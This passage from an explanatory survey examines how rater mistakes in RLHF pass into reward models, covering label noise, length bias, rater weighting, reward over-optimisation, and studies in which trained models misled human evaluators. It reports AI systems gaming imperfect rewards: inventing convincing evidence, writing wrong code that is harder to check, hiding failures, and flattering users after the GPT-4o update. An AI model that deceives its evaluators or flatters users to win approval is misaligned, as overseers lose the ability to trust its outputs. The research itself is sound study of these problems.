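For practical use, they suggest building the covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to translate such representations into features that people can interpret, and the translation is linear, as the theory requires. The proposal is preliminary, and the theory mostly assumes that raters give exact numerical scores. The AI model would also have to represent what a rater mistakenly believes about an output, which may be harder than representing what is true of it.

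### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A rater can see everything that happened and still hold a mistaken belief that affects the label. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who watches a video of the car driving perfectly along the cliff may prefer the short road. But if the trained car will steer less precisely than the one in the video, training on the label will teach it to take a road where it is likely to go over the edge.

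In their preference model, the rater imagines how the agent will behave after training and judges each action by how well it would turn out for that agent. In the standard version, the rater imagines a perfect agent. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should instead imagine something close to the best agent that training can produce from the available comparisons. That best agent would be perfect if labels were unlimited and free of random error, and if the agent could learn any behaviour.

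They also prove that if mistaken beliefs lead the rater to misjudge an action's value by at most δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 2, the loss is at most 20. The proof assumes that each comparison covers a single action, that labels contain no random error and that the policy is consistent with all of them, so it doesn't apply directly to a chat model.

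In a simulation, an agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated rater held a correct or incorrect belief about how often. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four rates of random moves. When half of the moves were random, for example, the average return was −7.36 with a rater who assumed the correct rate and −8.45 with one who assumed a perfect agent. The exception was the 10% rate, where the rater who assumed a perfect agent did better (3.11 compared with 1.47).

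Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated car. All the driving was legal, but it was faster in one video of each pair and more cautious in the other. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither.

Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash was more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

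The analysis included 138 of the 259 participants, 46 in each group, and only the answers they were extremely confident in. The result is reasonable evidence that something as incidental as an earlier video can change preference labels. It is less clear that beliefs about the car's ability caused the change. Participants who saw the crash described the car as less safe, but watching a crash might make people favour caution for any driver. Showing some participants a crash by a different car would help separate the two explanations.

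If Dandekar and colleagues are right, the informed label depends partly on the agent in training. A rater who wants the same thing from two cars may be right to prefer the cliff road for only one of them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between batches of comparisons. This would take little effort, but raters would need to understand what the limitations imply.

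### Separating values from errors

All of these corrections start from some knowledge of what the rater believes. A more ambitious approach would infer the rater's beliefs and values together from their choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They modelled people who plan while holding false beliefs or giving in to temptation, then used Bayesian inference to estimate what those people believed and valued from what they chose.

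Suppose a man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A program that models him as rational will infer that he prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program could also allow for the possibility that he prefers the café when he thinks about it in advance but is tempted when the doughnuts are close. Similarly, if he walks to a restaurant that is closed, he may not have known it was closed. People given the same kind of evidence also explained choices by mistakes and temptation, and seemed to allow for these when judging what someone wanted.

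This works because the researchers decided in advance which mistakes were possible. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that researchers must make some such decision. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns those wants into actions. Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

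The raters who chose the polished but broken Python function may have wanted working code and missed the fault, or they may have cared only about polish and made no mistake. They may even have wanted the answer that was worse in every respect, but consistently fail to choose what they want. All three explanations can predict the same labels on every pair of answers, so collecting more labels will never rule any of them out.

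Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation of people's choices doesn't work either. The explanation that people want exactly what they choose is hardly longer than a description of the choices. The true explanation will probably be longer, because it has to describe both what people want and how they overlook things.

The silent log has the same problem if the developer doesn't know how suspicious the rater is. The labels show that (1 − q)(N − F) = 4. This fits a rater with 20% suspicion who values doing nothing at 0, one with no suspicion who values it at −1, and one with 50% suspicion who values it at 3. The agent should try to install for the second rater and do nothing for the other two.

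Further assumptions can settle such cases. A developer could ask the rater, "How likely is it that the agent hid a failure?" An answer of 20% would fix q and therefore N − F. The answer is also behaviour, so the developer has to assume that the rater is honest and that the stated belief is the one behind the label. These assumptions seem reasonable for a question this specific. Asking raters whether an answer's confident tone influenced them is less safe, because they may not know.

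The developer could also let the rater see everything in some cases. If some logs record every command, the rater can compare an agent that did nothing with one that failed, and the developer can learn directly from the labels that the difference is 5. Combined with the labels on silent logs, this also gives the rater's suspicion, since 1 − q must be 4/5. The method assumes that raters value outcomes the same way whether they see or infer them, and that they judge correctly when nothing is hidden. The second assumption fails for the Python function, which the rater misjudged even though its code was on the screen.

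A third possibility is to assume that raters' suspicions match how often agents really hide failures. The developer can measure that rate without asking anyone. But the rate changes during training, and raters may not keep up.

None of these assumptions determines which influences on a choice count as mistakes. For example, a developer who wants to correct for a preference for long answers must first decide how much of that preference is an error, and can't work this out from the labels alone.

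## How rater errors pass into the reward model

The standard way to fit a reward model treats every preference label as correct, even when the rater missed or misunderstood something, so mistakes in the labels end up in the rewards. Random errors mostly make the differences between rewards too small, while systematic errors can make the model rank worse answers above better ones.

### Random error

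Suppose attentive raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, but a careless click reverses each label with probability ε, the *flip rate*. A label for A can then come from a rater who preferred A and clicked correctly, or from one who preferred B and clicked the wrong button:

observed share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.80 and ε is 0.25, A gets 65% of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward falls from log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. A still has the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below one half, so more labels still help to show that A is ahead. But A's share is now 15 points above an even split instead of 30, so a developer needs roughly four to six times as many labels to be as sure of A's lead as it would be without rater errors.

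Large differences shrink the most. If 99 in 100 attentive raters would reject an answer with a dangerous drug dose, the true difference is 4.60, but with a flip rate of 25% the reward model will learn a difference of only 1.07. The true difference is 3.3 times the true difference between A and B, but the learned difference is only 1.7 times the learned difference between A and B.

Random error can even make the reward model favour the wrong answer if it is more common on some kinds of pair. Suppose attentive raters would choose a correct answer over an equally tidy wrong one 80% of the time (a reward difference of 1.39), and a tidy answer over an equally correct untidy one 73% of the time (a difference of 1). Correctness is harder to check, so a quarter of the labels on the first kind of pair are flipped, and none on the second. The reward model will then give correctness a value of 0.62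 and tidiness a value of 1. If it adds these values, it will score a tidy wrong answer above an untidy correct one, although most labels favoured the better answer on both kinds of pair.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed labels in four public datasets and fitted reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As the formula implies, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing. Shen and colleagues write that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, but in their figures, models trained with 30% of labels reversed kept only 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. For a model with a best accuracy of 70%, keeping 79% of that would mean being right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

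*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs for testing reward models. Average accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced at random, and 75.7% with half replaced. A random replacement matches the original about half the time, so replacing half the labels is like flipping about 25% of them. Safety scores fell little, while scores for reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more.

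Developers may not notice the damage from wrong labels. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, reversing 10% of the labels in an Anthropic dataset lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But for a small model, the average difference in reward halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two responses differed most in reward, the models still learned most of what they had learned before. When Wu reversed the 30% where the responses differed least, the models learned almost none of it. This is worrying because raters disagree most on close pairs, as OpenAI's summarisation researchers did among themselves.

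More labels usually help, but not always. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) simulated a rater who made mistakes and found that adding comparisons appeared to make the learned reward worse. Compared with a reward learned from perfect labels, the reward learned from faulty labels looked closer to the true reward on behaviour like that in the training data, but was further from it on the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning. Errors that average out on familiar examples may therefore still affect how a reward model generalises.

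### Systematic error

Now suppose that nobody clicks carelessly, but B is longer than A and raters treat the extra length as worth 2 points of reward. A's true lead of 1.39 becomes a deficit of 0.61, and A gets 35% of the labels. The order reverses whenever the bonus for length is larger than the true difference in quality.

As with the broken Python function, more labels would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order.

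The bonus matters less when one answer is much better than the other, so it could become a bigger problem as models improve and their answers get closer in quality. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) makes the same point about evaluation, where biases become more noticeable as systems become harder to tell apart.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of error in one experiment. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's data, after reversing some labels either at random or according to the answers' length. It also tested Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed to withstand faulty labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

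| Labels reversed | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Reversing 10% of labels by length harmed ordinary DPO more than reversing 40% at random. Small differences may be due to chance, since DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels reversed by length than with 10%, but the difference between the effects of length-based and random errors is large.

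Dr.DPO did better than DPO at every level of random label error. But when 20% or more of the labels were reversed based on response length, it did worse than both DPO and guessing. This is probably because robust methods discount labels that conflict with the pattern they have learned, and once a model has learned to judge by length, those labels are often the correct ones.

### Raters with different standards

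Developers usually pool labels from many raters and leave the raters' identities out of the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from that input. This includes who the rater was, any mistakes they made and the criterion they applied.

With hidden context, the fitted reward provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any value to any answer.

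This can produce a surprising winner. For example, a question about a drug might get three answers. Answer A gives the correct dose in one sentence, B gives a wrong dose in a long, well-written reply, and C gives a wrong dose in a long, badly written one. Of 100 raters, 60 check the dose and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 don't check it but like long answers, and rank them B, C, A.

A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted reward is therefore highest for B, although most raters checked the dose and ranked A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have had the highest reward.

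Pooling can also produce a poor result even when no rater is mistaken. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If 80% of users gain 1 point from the change and 20% lose 10 points, users are on average 1.2 points worse off. The labels show only which answer each user preferred, so a large loss counts no more than a small gain.

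As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on Anthropic data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged whether the model avoided harmful requests. The method identified cases where the two aims conflicted. A developer can see from a wide range that raters disagree, but not which of them were better informed.

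### What better working conditions add

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that informed labels produce better reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and had people and language models check the labels. In one experiment, they varied the resources available to the human raters.

The same raters compared three sets of pairs of answers, similar in subject, objectivity and controversiality. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had criteria written by a language model, including the qualities a good answer should have and guidelines for that particular pair. For the third, they followed the full protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. They had to search when a task involved checking facts and have an AI run the code when it involved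 programming, but they were not allowed to leave the whole judgement to an AI.

| Raters' working conditions | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With written criteria | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With criteria, search, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people rated throughout, so the gains can't come from hiring more skilled raters. This makes the experiment close to a test of idealised feedback, in which the same judges get better evidence and tools. Ordinary labels, the first condition, added only 0.4 points and may have added nothing. Before the raters started, Liu and colleagues had fitted a reward model to each of the three sets and found that the scores already differed by up to 0.6 points. The full protocol's lead of 2.1 points over written criteria is much harder to explain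 by differences between the sets.

The experiment doesn't show which aid mattered most, because it tested search, code execution and AI assistants together. It also covers only the first of eight rounds of labelling, and measures benchmark scores instead of the quality of a chat model trained on the rewards.

Liu and colleagues also showed the human labels to language models as examples, and these models then labelled many more pairs. Since the experiment left the rest of the process unchanged, some of the 3.2 points may have come from better AI labels. This would still be a benefit of informing the raters, but a developer who trains only on the human labels could see a smaller one.

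Two other results suggest that the quality of the checking mattered more than the amount of data. Label checking by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3. Training on 12 million extra unchecked pairs did not beat the starting model.

### Finding unreliable raters

A developer who can't give every rater these tools may try to identify the raters who make the most mistakes. A common check is to mix in test questions with known answers. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a rater who guesses will pass about 2% of the time, and one who is right 84% of the time will pass about 91% of the time.

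Checking raters with test questions works only if they do as well on real pairs. Easy questions will catch careless raters but not careful raters who favour long answers. To catch the second group, the developer needs questions in which the longer or more polished answer is wrong.

When the correct answers are unknown, a developer can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree with each other. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer key, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's accuracy against it. It then gives accurate raters more weight, updates the key, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

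A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. One rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first rater will agree with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two will agree with each other on 52%. For two raters with accuracies a and b:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters give three such equations, and if raters are right more often than not, the only solution is that they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Following the first rater is then more accurate than taking a majority vote, which would be right 79% of the time.

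This calculation fails when raters share errors. Suppose the two weaker raters both favour long answers. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree on 80% of pairs because they make many of the same mistakes. The equations then give an accuracy of about 60% for the best rater and 89% for the other two, so the developer would give the most weight to the two raters with the same bias.

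In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) weight raters by how much they agree with one another, measured by the covariance of their votes. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote beat a simple majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. Weighting helped most when raters differed widely in reliability.

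The method assumes independent errors and a majority of raters who want the same thing. It also needs every rater to label every pair, but developers often buy only one label per pair. Chhan and colleagues tested it only with simulated raters and robots, so the results don't show how well it handles the shared biases of real people.

In one of their tests, 11 simulated raters wanted a robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights separated the two groups. A low weight can therefore mean that a rater belongs to a minority with a different aim, so developers should look into the disagreement before discarding that rater's labels.

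Users of a chat model are harder to check because they write their own prompts, which rules out test questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability:

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a user who chooses the stronger model 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of one half. In simulations with 400 users, Cai and Li used DPO to train a model on only the labels from the most attentive 80%. Its win rate against the untrained model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on all the labels.

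Their model assumes that inattentive users choose between two answers at random. A user who always prefers the more polished answer would look very attentive if the stronger model also writes more polished answers, while a careful user who prefers the weaker model because it better suits their unusual needs would look inattentive.

### Correcting the labels

Developers can also change how they fit the reward model. If they know the flip rate, they can reverse the earlier formula:

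p = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Correcting for a flip rate of 25% turns an observed share of 65% back into the original 80%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the developer assumes a rate of 35% instead, the same labels imply that every attentive rater would choose A.

This correction makes systematic error worse. When the bonus for length reduces A's share to 35%, correcting for an imaginary flip rate of 25% reduces it further, to 20%, which strengthens the wrong preference for B.

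A single flip rate also can't show which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each label. The method first trains a model in the usual way. Labels that match the model's ranking keep a reliability of 1, and labels that contradict it get a lower one. If the contradiction is strong enough, the reliability falls to 0 and the method treats the label as reversed.

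Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method when each pair has only one label. If the true difference in reward is d, and a flipped label is as likely as a correct one, even someone who knows d will misclassify the label with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is about 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. When the difference is 1, attentive raters would split 73 to 27, so a label for the less popular answer may be a careless click or a sincere minority choice.

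In the language-model experiments, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of deliberately reversed labels grew from 10% to 30%. The proof that the method works assumes that the initial model points in the right direction, which may be true when errors are random. If most raters had favoured length over accuracy, the initial model would do so too, and the method could reverse the labels of the raters who had checked the facts.

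Filtering and reversing labels depend on a similar assumption. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it. Wu found that reversing labels on the closest pairs did severe harm. The two studies may have selected different kinds of pair, because a low score can mean that two answers are about equally good or that the scoring model ranks them in the opposite order to the label.

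Liu and colleagues also reversed labels that had failed their checks. Adding some of the relabelled pairs to the training data raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. They had some reason to trust the checks over the original labels, because the standard for the checks came from raters who had used search and other tools. A checker trained on ordinary labels would give much weaker grounds for overruling a rater.

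Raters could be asked to explain their choices, but a sensible explanation is weak evidence that a label records a considered preference. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. On 200 occasions, the page where they wrote their justification showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. In 91% of these cases, they didn't report the switch, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Some may simply have forgotten which answer they chose, since they couldn't see both while writing, but their explanations would still be weak evidence of why they chose it.

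### When label errors matter less

Raters can disagree with a better judge without making the resulting policy worse. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from a crowd of people with labels from a program on three simulated control tasks: standing, walking and running. Policies trained on the two kinds of label could perform similarly even when the labels didn't agree closely. Policies performed better with human labels early in training, but better with the program's labels at the end. Training only on examples where human raters agreed with one another didn't meaningfully improve the policy.

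This is consistent with the mathematics of random error. If two judges disagree mostly on clips that are about equally good, or make unrelated mistakes, reward models fitted to their labels can still rank behaviour similarly. A developer who pays for closer agreement on such clips may gain very little.

The result is less reassuring for chat models, because someone reading medical advice often can't see that a dose is wrong, while someone watching a simulated figure can see it fall over. Metcalf and colleagues' finding suggests that a low agreement rate is not always a problem, and that the rate is a poor guide to how much harm label errors will do. But there can also be a serious problem when the rate is high, if the few disagreements all involve the same dangerous kind of answer.

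### Benchmarks that share the errors

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers that it did not see in training. Its score is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the answer labelled as better. If ordinary raters supplied the labels, the labels contain their errors.

Random errors in a benchmark's labels do limited harm. If a reward model is right with probability a and the labels are flipped at rate ε, independently of the model's errors, the model will score ε + (1 − 2ε)a on average. With a flip rate of 25%, a perfect model will score 75% and a model that is right 80% of the time will score 65%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 but the better model still ranks first.

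Systematic rater errors can make a worse reward model score higher than a better one. Suppose that every rater chooses a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one on 30% of pairs, and chooses correctly on the rest. A reward model that makes the same choices will agree with the raters 100% of the time, while a model that always prefers the correct answer will agree with them 70% of the time. A developer who selects the model with the higher score will choose the one that repeats the raters' errors.

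Gehrmann ran a small experiment that illustrates the difficulty, although it tested general language models used as judges instead of trained reward models. The models judged whether the source article supported a summary, and they matched the human labels roughly 70% to 74% of the time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries. If their disagreements with the human labels had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 60%.

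On about a fifth of the summaries, then, both models must have agreed with each other and disagreed with the human label. The models may share a weakness, or they may have detected things the raters missed. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and finding out would take a closer reading of the disputed summaries.

A benchmark can reveal a shared error if its labels come from a source other than raters' preferences, such as unit tests or planted mistakes. It can also separate correctness from a feature that raters are known to like. RM-Bench does this with style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, an earlier Skywork reward model scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 42.1% on these hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. Their best new model without reversed labels scored 86.5% on the same pairs. But someone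 had to suspect a bias towards style before building a test for it, and a reward model may have learned other biases from its raters that nobody has thought to test for.

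## What happens when a model is trained to win raters' approval

A reward model that ranks nearly all ordinary answers correctly can still be a poor guide for training, because training changes which answers the policy produces. Answers that the reward model overrates may be very rare at first, but they get high rewards, so training makes them more common.

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers to some question are plain and correct, and the reward model scores them 1. Another 39% are obviously wrong and score 0. The last 1% are wrong but polished, like the broken Python function, and score 2. On pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, this reward model scores the correct one higher 97.5% of the time.

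One simple way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest reward.

| Answers sampled (n) | Average reward | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 94% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 85% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |

Picking the highest-reward answer from a small sample helps a lot because it removes the obviously wrong answers. A larger sample will probably contain a polished wrong answer, which the reward model will score highest. The average reward keeps rising as the sample grows, so a developer who tracks only the reward won't notice that the answers are getting worse.

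### Over-optimisation

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in RLHF. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

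The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's mistakes undo that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after sampling up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

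Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose an answer's reward equals its quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose reward is 2 points above average would then have an expected quality 1 point above average. Choosing answers with higher rewards would raise expected quality by only half as much as the reward, but it would never lower expected quality.

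Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer improves the answer. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

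A developer can respond by collecting fresh labels on the policy's new answers and refitting the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. But this helps only if the raters judge the new answers correctly. The experiment couldn't test whether they do, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. In the earlier notation, it measured the gap between R^train and R^human but not the gap between R^human and R*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look, from the camera's angle, as if it was grasping a ball. Collecting more labels from that angle would have rewarded the same behaviour.

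The problem also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

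*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It proposes a new formula that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in its results. It too describes performance that can level off or fall as optimisation continues. The gold labels again come from a model, so this is further evidence about imperfect reward models, not about mistaken raters.

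### Answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues used real evaluators to study the gap between R^human and R*. They tested whether ordinary RLHF would make a model better at persuading people without making it more accurate.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program. Each problem had an average of 34 unit tests, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests for its problem.

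For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B against two reward models: a task-specific one fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments, and a general one fitted to votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they simulated one. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

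They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per item and could consult the passage. They also recruited 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per item and could run the programs on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
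|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators of the trained model were wrong more than half the time.

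The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, with only 10 evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so people weren't trying less hard.

The reasons evaluators gave help explain what changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, it produced convincing statistics and well-chosen quotations. The earlier version also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which readers noticed. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to spot.

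Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but was laid out so clearly that its fault was easy to find.

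Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards were responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

### What the reward models were shown

The reading experiments had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the story that the arguments it scored were about. Each could therefore reward plausibility but could not check accuracy.

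The policy saw little of the story either. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the question. In their own runs of the code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively for a guess.

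Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. An appendix omits the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the list as shorthand. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that the limits were intentional and reflected real evaluation, in which people lack time to check long documents. Many raters do lack that time, but in this experiment the reward model received less information than the evaluators, who had the passage.

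Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but this time they supplied full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but this last run suggests that the choice of model or prompt mattered too.

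They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific experiment or the programming experiment. They found that the programming experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't test how much this mattered.

The finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands, because evaluators really did judge those outputs. But the reading experiments no longer show that a well-run RLHF process would have this effect. They are better evidence about a narrower case, in which the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the policy can't find the right ones. The rater with the silent log was in a similar position, and the outcome resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predict. The programming result is less affected, but it relies on a simulated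 reward, and all of Wen and colleagues' policies were small models with 7 billion parameters.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading behaviour, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case of training on users' approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

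OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as Sharma and colleagues found with crowd workers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse.

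This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no separate figures for the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the ratings were probably one of several causes.

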